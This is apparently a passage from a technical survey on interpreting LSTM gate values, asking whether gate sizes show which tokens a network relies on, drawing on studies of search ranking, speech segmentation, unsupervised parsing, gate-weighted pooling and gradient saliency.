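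"Paint" is a content word and the subject of the page, but it is also why the page doesn't answer the query. Human assessors rated the match as bad, so this pair doesn't fit Palangi and colleagues' explanation of the small gates, which is that training maximises the similarity of a query and a title that match well. The title's LSTM also doesn't take the query as input, so it would compute the same gates for this title if the user had searched for "best paint for a bathtub". The gates therefore reflect only how the network processes these words in this title, not which words matter for a particular query.

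Palangi and colleagues measure importance a second way, and the results conflict with the gate values. They take the ten most active entries in the final vector and count how many change markedly at each word. A word is a keyword if this count is above four in both a left-to-right LSTM and a right-to-left one. Among the words with counts from both LSTMs, only one in each title qualifies. In the hotel title it is "discount", with counts of five and seven, and in the bathtub title it is the second "paint", with eight and nine. Most input gates were nearly closed at both words.

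The two measures can conflict because they describe different steps of the computation. The count uses the hidden state, which changes when the output gate opens or closes even if nothing new has entered memory. Alternatively, the ten most active entries may be among the few whose input gates stayed open. A reader who relied on the input gates alone would have dismissed the only words that passed the keyword test.

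### What averaging over a gate vector hides

These plots and averages depend on how open the gates usually are. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) measured this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs with one to three layers to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel source code. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and plotted how often each gate was in each state on test text.

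Karpathy and colleagues found that several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so the corresponding memory entries kept nearly everything they received. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, and no output gate was consistently open or closed. In the second and third layers of a three-layer network, many gates were usually close to 0 or 1, while most values in the first layer were in between. The researchers could not explain this difference, but it appeared in all of their models.

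Gates that barely change raise a layer's average without distinguishing tokens. If 40 forget gates out of 100 stay at 0.95, they add 0.38 to the mean at every character, and any difference between characters must come from the other 60. The layer also matters, because the same text would give a fairly even heat map in one layer and a high-contrast one in another. Karpathy and colleagues found their interpretable units by looking at single memory entries. An average over the layer would have hidden the unit that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, over stretches of up to about 230 characters, and the one that counted down the length of a line.

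The training method can also change which gate varies most from word to word. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) compares an ordinary LSTM with a variant whose training pushes gates towards 0 or 1. In the ordinary network, gate values are spread fairly evenly, and the mean input gate is sometimes below 0.5 even for a word as meaningful as "wrong". In the variant, input gates are large at every word, so they barely distinguish one word from another. The forget gates vary more, but they are low mostly at conjunctions, punctuation marks and clause boundaries, so a low value is not a reliable sign that an important new word is replacing old content.

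Plots of single units have produced more consistent results. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) follows up on the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an English language model. For each of four models, it plots the gates of the unit whose removal did the most damage. In all four, the input gate rises at the subject, and the forget gate then stays near its maximum until the verb.

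In some units with this pattern, the input gate opens for both singular and plural subjects, while in others it opens only for plural ones. In the second kind, the gate stays low at a singular subject, even though that subject determines the verb's form just as much as a plural one would. The network may treat singular as the default or store it in another unit. So even in a unit known to matter for the task, a low input gate doesn't show that the token is unimportant to the prediction.

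### Gates and the boundaries between speech sounds

Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, trained an LSTM with 256 units to produce the acoustic features of a British speaker's voice, one frame every 5 milliseconds, from a description of the text. Peaks in the average of all its forget gates lined up closely with the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words.

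They did not find this surprising, because the description of the text given to the network already marks where each phoneme begins and ends. The direction of the effect is less obvious. A peak in the forget gates means that the network keeps more of its old memory at the boundary than elsewhere, though one might expect it to clear its memory when a new sound starts, which would make the gates dip.

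Wu and King also retrained the network with each gate removed in turn and had 30 native speakers compare the resulting speech. Listeners preferred the full LSTM to the version without a forget gate by 74.3% to 20.3%. Removing the input gate or the output gate made no significant difference, so the LSTM did not need the gate that people most often read as a sign of importance for this task.

Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the boundary information from the input and turned the visual impression into a measurement. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, on 4,620 utterances from TIMIT, a corpus of recorded English speech. The network had 32 recurrent units in its encoder and saw no phoneme labels. For each frame $t$ they averaged a gate over the units to get $\bar{g}_t$, and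 then took the change to the next frame:

$$\Delta \bar{g}_t = \bar{g}_{t+1} - \bar{g}_t$$

They marked a boundary wherever this change exceeded a threshold and was larger than at the frames on either side. A mark counted as correct if it fell within a 20-millisecond tolerance window.

F1 scores can be misleadingly high for a program that marks far too many boundaries. A rule that marks one every 40 milliseconds finds 99.99% of the true boundaries and has an F1 score of 71. Wang and colleagues therefore used the R-value, which penalises excess marks and is only 30.53 for that rule.

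| Source of the boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| Update gate of the GRU | 82.54 |
| Clustering of similar neighbouring frames | 81.61 |
| Forget gate of the LSTM | 79.15 |
| Reset gate of the GRU | 78.94 |
| Input gate of the LSTM | 70.75 |
| A boundary every 80 ms | 62.17 |
| Output gate of the LSTM | 61.97 |

The LSTM's forget gate tracks boundaries far better than guessing them at regular intervals, but its output gate does no better than guessing. These results use the best threshold for each method, so they are somewhat optimistic. Conventional clustering, which uses no gates, does better than any of the LSTM's gates and almost as well as the GRU's update gate. This suggests that the boundaries are fairly easy to find in the sound itself, and that the gates follow them because the sound changes there. Still, when Wang and colleagues added the gates to a network that detects boundaries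 from its own errors in predicting the next frame, the R-value improved from 76.10 to 83.16.

The method detects phoneme boundaries from changes in gate values, so its accuracy is not evidence that frames with large gates are important. Adding 0.1 to every gate value would leave the detected boundaries where they were. If the mean gate is 0.3 throughout one phoneme and 0.7 throughout the next, the rise correctly marks the boundary. Treating gate size as importance would make each frame of the second phoneme more than twice as important as each frame of the first, but nothing in the task supports that. The autoencoder has to reproduce every frame, and its training objective counts them all equally.

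Whether a gate rises or falls also matters. Wang and colleagues observe that the GRU's gates vary in roughly the same way as the LSTM's forget gate and look like a mirror image of its input gate. Their segmentation rule counts only rises, so it may underrate an input gate that falls at boundaries. According to their equations, a high update gate overwrites the GRU's state, whereas a high forget gate preserves the LSTM's. Similar curves would then mean that the GRU writes more at a boundary while the LSTM keeps more. However, Wu and King define the update gate the other way round, and if the software that Wang and colleagues used did so as well, both networks would keep more at a boundary. The segmentation works equally well under either definition, because it doesn't depend on what the gate does to the memory.

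*Visual Alignment Constraint for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (2021) examines LSTMs that identify signs in video. On the training data, average gate values peaked at about the same frames as the network's predictions. This correlation appeared to weaken as further training improved the part of the network that processes images, and the input and output gate values became larger and smoother.

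### Parse trees from forget gates

In text, the closest counterpart to a phoneme boundary is the boundary of a phrase. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, designed an LSTM, the ON-LSTM, whose gates are meant to follow the nesting of phrases within a sentence. They put the memory entries in a fixed order, from short-term to long-term, and added a *master forget gate* that makes erasing follow this order:

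$$\tilde{f}_t = \text{cumsum}\big(\text{softmax}(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)\big)$$

The softmax produces positive numbers that sum to one, and cumsum replaces each number with the running total. The gate's values therefore rise from near 0 at the short-term end to 1 at the long-term end. With four entries, a softmax of (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) gives a gate of (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0). To erase a long-term entry, the network must also erase the entries before it. A second master gate controls writing in a similar way, and the ordinary gates make finer adjustments where the two master gates overlap.

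The number of entries minus the sum of the gate values indicates how much the network erases at a token. In the example it is 4 - 2.3 = 1.7 entries. Shen and colleagues interpret a large value as the end of a large phrase, since most of what the network had stored is no longer useful. To get a tree, they split the sentence just before the token with the largest value, then repeat this within each part. If "chased" has the largest value in "the dog chased the cat", the result is ((the dog) (chased (the cat))), which is how a linguist would bracket it.

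An earlier study trained a network only to predict the next word of newspaper text and compared its trees with trees drawn by linguists. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, repeated the test on an ordinary two-layer LSTM, using only the sum of its forget gates at each token. The F1 scores below combine the share of a method's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it finds.

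| Source of the trees | F1 on the full test set |
|---|---|
| Random trees | 18.4 |
| Always branching to the right | 39.8 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 20.0 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 47.7 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary LSTM, layer 1 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, layer 2 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | 47.0 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers, mirrored procedure | 33.8 |

The ordinary LSTM does about as well as the special design, except on sentences of up to ten words, where it scores 60.1 against 65.1. This is encouraging for interpreting gates, because a plain sum of forget gates is about the simplest measure of gate size, and it evidently has some relation to sentence structure.

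Dyer and colleagues' main point, however, is that the splitting procedure favours certain trees regardless of the gate values. It can produce only 13 of the 14 possible trees for a five-word sentence, and this proportion shrinks towards zero as sentences get longer. It is also biased towards right-branching trees. Given random scores, it is twice as likely to produce a phrase of a given length at the end of the sentence as at the beginning. This bias helps on English, which mostly branches to the right.

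The bias gives the procedure only a small advantage when scores are random. In Dyer and colleagues' simulation, the procedure averages an F1 of 19.9, compared with 18.3 if all trees are equally likely and 16.8 for a mirrored version that puts the splitting token in the left-hand phrase. So the bias can't by itself account for a score of 47. But random trees are too easy a comparison. A program that ignores the words and always branches to the right scores 39.8, which leaves about seven points to attribute to the forget gates. Two of the ON-LSTM's three layers score below 39.8.

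Mirroring the procedure lowers the ordinary LSTM's score from 47.0 to 33.8, although the gates are the same. Some of that drop is expected, because a network that erases old content on reading "chased" has presumably started a new phrase with that word, and the mirrored procedure attaches it to the old one. But a 13-point difference from one decision made outside the network means that the score doesn't measure the gates alone. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied an unbiased procedure to hidden states instead of gates, and found that an LSTM's scores for the two branching directions differed by only 2.5 points.

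### From word class and structure to importance

These correlations show that gates respond to their input in a regular way. They can be good enough to build a tool on, as with the speech segmenter, and they can suggest what a network might be doing. For example, Wang and Jiang's account of mismatches would have been hard to think of without the plots, and it is specific enough to test.

However, a word's class can't show what a particular prediction depended on, because the class stays the same when the word's importance changes. "Cat" is always a noun, but it may determine the label when the premise is about a dog and is just another match when the premise is about a cat. An average over content words combines these cases, so it can't show whether the gate responds to the difference. Comparing the gate's values at the same word in both cases would show this. Stop words are also the most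 frequent words in the language, so the difference of 0.06 might reflect frequency as much as importance.

A network that tracked phrases perfectly could also have its most distinctive gate values at words that readers would consider unimportant. Phrases often open with "the" or "of", which mark boundaries the network may need to track but seldom decide a label.

Connecting a gate to a prediction requires observing both. Ghaeini and colleagues did this by examining gradients alongside their gate plots. Lakretz and colleagues chose which units to plot by how removing them affected the output.

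## Gate sizes as weights for pooling a sentence

A network's designer can also use gate sizes to weight the tokens in a summary of the sentence, which the network then uses to make its prediction. Checking whether this summary improves accuracy tests the claim that gate sizes are useful as weights.

An LSTM outputs one hidden state per token, but most classifiers need a fixed-length input. Pooling reduces the list of hidden states to a single vector.

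Suppose that one dimension of the hidden state has the values 0.2, 0.9 and -0.4 at three tokens. Keeping only the last state gives -0.4. Mean pooling gives 0.23. Max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension separately, gives 0.9. A weighted average with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 gives 0.57, and in attention pooling the network learns to produce weights like these. A common version, which Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, set out alongside the simpler methods, compares each hidden state with a learned query vector $q$:

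$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(h_t \cdot q)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j \cdot q)}, \qquad v = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

How much the pooling method matters depends on the rest of the network. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, trained bidirectional LSTMs on SNLI and got 78.2% accuracy with mean pooling, 82.5% with attention and 84.5% with max pooling. Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018), in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, used three layers instead and found almost no difference. Their network scored 84.9% with the last hidden states, 85.0% with mean pooling and 85.3% with max pooling.

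Learned weights do not always transfer. When Conneau and colleagues reused their SNLI encoders on other tasks, mean pooling did slightly better than attention, although it had been four points worse on SNLI. They suspect that attention had specialised in the parts of a sentence that are useful for SNLI. Mean pooling is still in use. For example, *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (Shi, Balazia and colleagues, 2026) averages the hidden states of a bidirectional LSTM to estimate how psychiatric patients experienced an interview.

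### An encoder that weights tokens by gate size

Chen and colleagues built their gated encoder for RepEval 2017, a competition on MultiNLI. The organisers wanted to compare ways of representing sentences, so they required a fixed-length vector for each sentence and banned attention between the premise and the hypothesis. Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) explain the ban in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* by noting that models with such attention differ mainly in how they align the two sentences.

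The encoder represents each word by joining a pre-trained embedding to a vector computed from the word's letters. Three bidirectional LSTM layers then process the sentence. Each layer after the first receives the word representations along with the hidden states of the layer below.

The weights come from the gates of the top layer. At each token, the encoder joins the input gates of the two directions into one vector and takes its L2 norm, which gives a single number $s_t$. Dividing by the sum of these numbers over the sentence gives weights that add up to one, and the encoder uses these to average the hidden states:

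$$v_g = \frac{s_1 h_1 + s_2 h_2 + \dots + s_n h_n}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}$$

If a three-token sentence has norms of 6, 9 and 5, the weights are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues call this gated attention. It is appealing in practice because the LSTM computes its gates anyway, whereas learned attention needs another small network to produce its weights.

They also tried weighting by $\|1 - f_t\|_2$ or $\|o_t\|_2$ instead of $\|i_t\|_2$. They give no reason for subtracting the forget gate from 1, but it follows from what the gate does. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9 in every dimension at "in" and "the", where the network keeps most of its memory, and 0.6 at "nap", where it replaces more. Weighting by the forget gate itself would give "nap" a quarter of the total, less than either function word. After the subtraction the values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and "nap" gets two thirds. This weighting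 makes sense if the network erases old content mainly when something important arrives, but less sense if it erases content that has stopped being useful, because the weight then goes to whichever token comes next.

The output-gate version applies the gate twice, because the hidden state is already the output gate multiplied by the tanh of the memory. If two tokens have the same memory but output gates of 0.4 and 0.8 in every unit, their hidden states differ by a factor of two and their terms in the weighted sum differ by a factor of four.

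Chen and colleagues concatenate the gate-weighted vector with the mean-pooled and max-pooled vectors of the same hidden states, so it makes up only a third of the final representation. They give the classifier the premise and hypothesis vectors, their absolute difference and their elementwise product. The classifier has two hidden layers, and they train the whole network together.

This design limits what its weights could reveal about importance, however well it performs, partly because the encoder computes each sentence's gates without access to the other sentence, as Palangi and colleagues' search model did. In a hypothesis about a kid taking a nap, "nap" therefore gets the same weight whether the kid in the premise is playing, which makes the pair a contradiction, or already asleep.

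Training now adjusts the gates both to control the LSTM's memory and to set the pooling weights, so an error in the prediction can change them by either route. A gate that opens at "nap" in this network might stay half closed in an ordinary LSTM. If the pooling method succeeds, that is therefore direct evidence about gates trained to act as weights, but only indirect evidence about the gates in other networks.

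### What the gates add to accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared the three gates and also removed parts of the encoder one at a time. They call the matched and mismatched halves of MultiNLI's test data "in-domain" and "cross-domain".

| Version of the encoder | In-domain accuracy (%) | Cross-domain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the input gate | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Weights from one minus the forget gate | 72.9 | 73.1 |
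| Weights from the output gate | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| No gate-weighted vector | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Input gate, no letter-based vectors | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| Input gate, no difference or product | 69.7 | 69.2 |
| Input gate, no word embeddings | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Average of five networks | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Weighting by the input gate adds 0.7 points in-domain and nothing cross-domain. The output gate adds 0.9 points in-domain and loses 0.2 cross-domain, while the forget gate adds 0.1 and loses 0.5. Leaving out the letter-based vectors lowers the score about as much as leaving out the gate-weighted vector. Leaving out the difference and product lowers it several times more.

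A gain of 0.7 points corresponds to about 70 more correct answers on the 9,796 in-domain test pairs. With that many pairs, an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of about 0.45 points from the choice of test pairs alone. Chen and colleagues report a single score for each version, with no measure of how much the score varies between training runs. Averaging the predictions of five networks that differed only in their random starting values raised accuracy by 1.4 points in-domain and 1.3 cross-domain, more than any gate did.

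The scores may not cover the same pairs. The input-gate score in the table comes from the competition, which ranked entries on 75% of the test set. Chen and colleagues did not enter the versions with other gates or with parts removed, so they may have scored these on the full test set. Nangia and colleagues expected full-set scores to differ slightly from competition scores.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is also unclear. Nangia and colleagues describe the baseline as unspecified, but it presumably keeps the mean-pooled and max-pooled vectors and drops the gate-weighted one. Its sentence vector would then be a third shorter and its classifier smaller, so some of the 0.7 points could come from having a third vector of any kind. Shuffling the gate weights among the tokens of each sentence and retraining would test this. If the gain survived, it would not depend on which tokens had large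 gates.

Other results from the same period suggest that gates are dispensable here. The best single entry in the in-domain half of the competition scored 74.5% without attention within sentences. Another team improved the baseline LSTM by more than 2.5 points by switching from mean to max pooling. Chen, Ling and Zhu, who had all worked on the gated encoder, later trained a three-layer network with max pooling alone. It scored 73.6% in-domain, as good as the gated encoder, and 73.0% cross-domain, 0.6 points worse.

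### The comparison with learned attention on SNLI

Gate-weighted pooling's more impressive result is 85.5% on SNLI, which Chen and colleagues present as the best result without attention between the sentences. They compare it with 84.2% for a bidirectional LSTM with learned attention, from *Learning Natural Language Inference using Bidirectional LSTM model and Inner-Attention* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2016). That network first averages the hidden states to get a rough summary of the sentence, then uses the summary as the query for weighting the sentence's own words.

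Most of the 1.3-point lead over learned attention probably has little to do with gates, so it isn't strong evidence that gate weights work better than weights learned for the purpose. The gated encoder also differs from the attention network in having three LSTM layers with shortcuts between them, letter-based vectors, and added mean and max pooling. Chen, Ling and Zhu's later networks give an idea of how much these other parts contribute. Their versions with plain pooling had similar layers and word representations but no gate weights or attention, and all of them beat 84.2%. Even the one that kept only the last hidden states reached 84.9%. This comparison is not exact either, because by Chen, Ling and Zhu's count the hidden states in these networks had 1,200 entries, against 600 in the gated encoder.

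### How flat the weights can be

Attention can give almost all of its weight to one token because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Gate-weighted pooling instead uses weights proportional to the norms, so the weights can differ only as much as the norms do.

For a gate vector with $d$ entries, the norm depends on the mean and variance of the entries:

$$\|g\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,(\text{mean}^2 + \text{variance})}$$

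Chen and colleagues do not report the gate values in their encoder, but the averages that Wang and Jiang measured can serve as stand-ins: 0.287 for stop words and 0.347 for content words. Take a sentence with five words of each kind, and assume for now that all the entries of a gate vector are equal. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ then cancels, and the weights are

$$\frac{0.287}{5(0.287 + 0.347)} \approx 0.091 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.347}{5(0.287 + 0.347)} \approx 0.109$$

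A plain mean gives every word a weight of 0.100, so the content words make up 50% of the sentence vector. Weighting by gate size raises their share to about 55%.

The weights change little if the entries vary. If Wang and Jiang's standard deviations described the spread within a gate vector, the weights would be 0.090 and 0.110. If every entry were either fully open or fully closed, the norm would be the square root of the number of open entries, and the weights would be even closer together, at about 0.095 and 0.105.

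"Not" stands out a little more. Its average gate is 0.444, which gives it a weight of 0.133 if it replaces one of the stop words. Even a word with every gate entry fully open would get a weight of at most 1/(1 + 2.7), or 0.27, if the other nine words had an ordinary mean gate of 0.3. A learned attention weight for the same word could be close to 1.

These figures come from a different network, which reads in one direction and whose gates scale the results of comparing two sentences. Chen and colleagues' encoder also uses its gates as pooling weights, so training could have made them more uneven. The version with the inverted forget gate could also have more uneven weights than the others. When forget gates are high, subtracting them from 1 makes small differences between them proportionally large, as with "nap" above.

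Nearly flat weights can still be useful, because the classifier also receives the plain mean. The gate-weighted vector minus the plain mean is a small multiple of the difference between the average content word and the average stop word, and a classifier can learn to amplify that difference. But if the weights are anything like this flat, the encoder would be taking an average that leans slightly towards nouns and verbs, and it would be misleading to describe it as attending to a few important words.

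### Averaging hidden states and the persistence of memory

Salton and Kelleher (2018), in *Persistence pays off*, use the gates less directly. They argue that a plain average of hidden states already reflects what an LSTM's gates mark as important, so there is no need to compute weights.

Their argument began with an unexpected result. In *Attentive Language Models*, Salton, Ross and Kelleher (2017) added learned attention to an LSTM that predicts the next word. At each step, the network weighted all the earlier hidden states in the sentence and added the result to the current one. They hoped the attention would pick out relevant words from far back, such as the subject when a verb was due. They plotted the weights for four sentences, two with modifiers after a noun and two with relative clauses, and found them spread almost evenly over the earlier words. The network still did well, with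 a perplexity of 70.1 on the Penn Treebank against 78.4 for a plain LSTM with over four times as many parameters.

Salton and Kelleher's explanation is that a plain average of hidden states gives more weight to information that the gates keep longer. If the gates keep a piece of information in memory for three steps, and the output gate lets it through each time, it appears in three hidden states and counts three times in the average, while information dropped after one step counts once.

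They tested this by replacing the learned attention with a plain average of the previous hidden states. Lower perplexity is better.

| Network | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of past hidden states | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| Learned attention, each state scored by itself | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| Learned attention, each state scored against the current one | 70.7 | 70.8 |

The plain average matches learned attention on the Penn Treebank and is 1.6 points worse than the better version of learned attention on WikiText-2, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. It also has slightly fewer parameters. Learned weights therefore add little to a plain average for sentences of up to 35 words, the longest in these experiments. Performance dipped when Salton and Kelleher averaged over longer stretches of text.

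The arithmetic behind their explanation is sound as far as it goes. A token's candidate is part of every later cell state, so averaging the cell states over a sentence of $T$ tokens multiplies the candidate $\tilde{c}_j$ by

$$\frac{1}{T}\, i_j \odot \sum_{t=j}^{T} \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k$$

This includes the later forget gates, which a heat map of input gates leaves out. (The hidden states add the output gates and the tanh.) But the sum also depends heavily on position, because earlier tokens can stay in memory for more steps. If every forget gate in a ten-token sentence is 0.9, the first token's sum is 6.5 and the last token's is 1. The order is reversed in the final cell state, where the first token keeps only 39% of its original weight and the last keeps all of it.

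A value that stays in memory for a long time isn't necessarily important, either. It may persist because nothing has replaced it, and some of the forget gates that Karpathy and colleagues examined were almost always open, whatever the text. Salton and Kelleher don't measure the gates or report any check that the words whose content lasts longest are the ones that help predict the next word. They admit that counting time steps is a relatively simplistic view of how an LSTM works.

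Perplexity cannot fill that gap, because averaging hidden states could help for other reasons. One, which Salton and colleagues suggested in the earlier paper, is that the recurrent connections don't have to carry as much context if past states are available directly. Another is that averaging makes training easier. Maini and colleagues measured the error signal that reached each hidden state early in the training of a film review classifier. Without pooling, the signal almost vanished in the middle of the review, but with any of the pooling methods it was nearly the same at every position. Mean pooling raised accuracy from 64.7% to 73.0% with 1,000 training reviews, but only from 86.6% to 87.1% with 10,000. Neither explanation requires the gates to keep important content longer than unimportant content.

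### Weights for each dimension

Chen and colleagues reduce each gate vector to its norm before using it, which discards the difference between dimensions.

Chen, Ling and Zhu's generalized pooling avoids this, although it doesn't use gates. A small network computes a separate weight from the hidden states for each token in each dimension, and the weights in each dimension sum to one. Mean pooling is the special case in which all the weights are equal, and max pooling is the one in which a single token gets all the weight in each dimension. The encoder pools five times, and a penalty during training encourages the five sets of weights to differ.

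This version scored 86.6% on SNLI, 73.8% on in-domain MultiNLI and 74.0% on cross-domain MultiNLI, which is 1.1, 0.3 and 0.4 points higher than the gated encoder. Separate weights for each dimension seem to help, since they also outperformed a single weight per token when Chen, Ling and Zhu compared the two on SNLI's development data. An LSTM's gates already have one entry per dimension, so the gated encoder could have used each entry as a separate weight, but neither paper includes this experiment.

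### Why accuracy cannot establish faithfulness

Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not test which tokens their encoder relied on. Even a large, repeatable accuracy gain from gate-weighted pooling would not have shown which tokens those were.

One reason, specific to this encoder, is that the classifier also receives the mean-pooled and max-pooled vectors and need not make much use of the gate-weighted one. If "nap" had the smallest gate in the sentence, its hidden state could still have the largest value in each of a hundred dimensions, and max pooling would pass those values to the classifier unchanged. A heat map of the gate weights would then show "nap" as the least important word even if the prediction depended on it.

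The input-gate and output-gate versions have the same accuracy, 73.55%, averaged over the two halves of the test set. Where the two gates rank a sentence's tokens differently, at most one ranking can be right about which tokens matter most, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

Chen, Ling and Zhu give an example of weights changing while accuracy barely changes. Their network predicts the age group of a tweet's author, and they plotted its weights for a tweet quoting Martin Luther King. Without a penalty for similar weights, three of the five sets of weights focused on "Martin" and the other two on "violent". With the penalty, the five sets varied much more. The two networks were 82.2% and 82.6% accurate.

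Networks with similar accuracy can also differ in how much they respond to irrelevant text. Maini and colleagues trained film review classifiers on 10,000 reviews, reaching 87.1% accuracy with mean pooling and 87.8% with max pooling. When they added random Wikipedia sentences before and after each test review, accuracy fell sharply with mean pooling but held up much better with max pooling.

It is even possible to improve accuracy with gates that carry no information about individual predictions. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SIFTER*, chose a set of positive and negative words and fixed the LSTM's input gate at 1 whenever one of them occurred. The network did no pooling and classified film review sentences from its last hidden state. Its accuracy was 85.37% on average over five runs, against 84.97% for an ordinary LSTM. That is a difference of about seven test sentences and roughly one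 standard deviation. (Yu and colleagues also write in one place that they chose the settings on the test set, and in another that they used the development set.)

Whether or not the gain is real, a heat map of this network's input gates would only reproduce the list of sentiment words. It would look excellent because every listed word would have the largest possible gate in every sentence, as a human reader might expect. But "wonderful" would have the same gate in a rave review, in "not wonderful" and in a sentence where the network relied on a different word.

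Gates could still be a good guide to what the encoder relied on in the cross-domain pairs, even though gate weights added nothing there. A measure can accurately show which tokens a network relies on without improving the network's performance, particularly if some of those tokens are the wrong ones to rely on. If a network wrongly depends on "the", a faithful measure would give "the" a high score, and using that score as a pooling weight might well lower accuracy.

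## Gradients and decompositions that include the gates

Several methods connect gates to a particular prediction. Ghaeini and colleagues measured the saliency of every gate in ESIM by differentiating the score for the predicted label. Other methods split the score into a part for each word. All of these methods combine the gate values with the content that passes through the gates.

### Gate saliency at "nap" and "with her family"

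Ghaeini and colleagues first looked at ESIM's attention, which compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis. The 50-dimensional version of ESIM correctly labelled all three pairs about the kid in the garden, whose hypotheses had her taking a nap, having fun with her family, or just having fun, but the attention maps for the three pairs looked similar. An attention map shows which words the network aligns, and the network aligns "garden" with "garden" whatever the label is.

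The saliency maps of the same attention values differed clearly. The most salient alignments included "is playing" with "taking a nap" in the contradictory pair and "kid" with "her family" in the neutral pair.

A second example compares a 300-dimensional ESIM with a 50-dimensional one. The hypothesis is "A man ordered a book", and the premise has either John or Mary ordering a book from Amazon. The larger network correctly predicts entailment for John and contradiction for Mary, while the smaller one predicts neutral for both. Their attention maps are again similar, but the saliency maps show that the larger network depends on the match between the name and "man", while the smaller one depends mainly on "ordered".

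The paper plots the norm of each gate vector at every word, along with the norm of its derivative, which measures the gate's saliency. In the LSTM layer after the alignment, gate saliency is concentrated on "nap" in the contradiction and on "with her family" in the neutral pair. In the layer before the alignment, saliency is more spread out, and in the contradiction it is high at "taking" and "in". The gate norms are also large at "with her family", but for "nap" the paper mentions only high saliency.

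These results are encouraging, but they come from a few chosen examples. Ghaeini and colleagues did not count how often saliency peaks at the deciding word across a test set, or check whether changing the salient words affects the prediction more than changing other words. They note that the right-to-left LSTM sometimes focuses on different parts of the sentence, and interpret the two directions as complementary. Without a quantitative test, a reader can't tell whether two different peaks are complementary or one is misleading.

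### What the derivative adds to gate size

There is a good mathematical reason to expect gate saliency to be more informative than gate size. Take a single memory entry, and hold all the later gates and candidates fixed. In the unrolled sum for the final cell state, the input gate of token $j$ occurs in only one term, so the derivative is the rest of that term:

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial i_j} = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, \tilde{c}_j$$

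The derivative therefore contains the two things that a heat map of input gates leaves out, namely the later forget gates and the candidate. Multiplying it by the gate gives the token's contribution exactly:

$$i_j \, \frac{\partial c_T}{\partial i_j} = i_j \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, \tilde{c}_j$$

In the earlier three-token example, where the order by gate size was the reverse of the order by contribution, the numbers are as follows.

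| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Derivative of the final memory | 0.770 | 0.045 | -0.600 |
| Gate times derivative | 0.308 | 0.041 | -0.300 |

Here the size of the derivative alone ranks the tokens correctly, but it won't always. A gate of 0.02 with a derivative of 0.9 is more salient than a gate of 0.8 with a derivative of 0.5, but multiplying each gate by its derivative gives a contribution of 0.018 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Ghaeini and colleagues plot the norm of the derivative without multiplying by the gate, so their plots show where a small change in a gate would matter, which can differ from where the gate lets a lot through. Taking the norm also discards the derivative's sign.

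For a classifier that reads the last hidden state, the derivative of a label's score has a further factor, the product of the readout weight, the last output gate and the slope of the tanh. A memory entry with no effect on the score therefore adds nothing to the saliency, although it counts towards gate size.

**Forget gates.** The derivative for a forget gate has a different meaning:

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial f_t} = \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, c_{t-1}$$

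Forget-gate saliency contains the previous memory in place of the current candidate. In the example, the memory before token 3 is 0.387 and the forget gate at token 3 is 0.9. Their product, 0.348, is the sum of the contributions of tokens 1 and 2. High forget-gate saliency at "nap" would thus show that the memory of the words *before* "nap" matters to the score, although a heat map would colour "nap".

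Ghaeini and colleagues observe that saliency is fairly consistent across the three gates of an LSTM, and they suggest interpreting the gates jointly. The training equations in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* offer a simple explanation for this consistency. At a given step, the derivatives for the input and forget gates share a factor, the sensitivity of the output to the cell state. The input gate's derivative multiplies this factor by the candidate, and the forget gate's multiplies it by the previous cell state. The output gate's derivative depends on the sensitivity to the hidden state, which also contributes to the shared factor. When these sensitivities are high, all three gates tend to be salient, so their agreement is not three separate pieces of evidence about a word.

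Multiplying a gate by its derivative gives a token's exact contribution only if the later gates and candidates are held fixed. Ordinary differentiation software doesn't hold them fixed, so the derivative also includes the gate's effect, through the hidden state, on the gates and candidates of later words. Gate saliency computed this way includes influence that a token's contribution misses, but multiplying it by the gate no longer gives the exact contribution.

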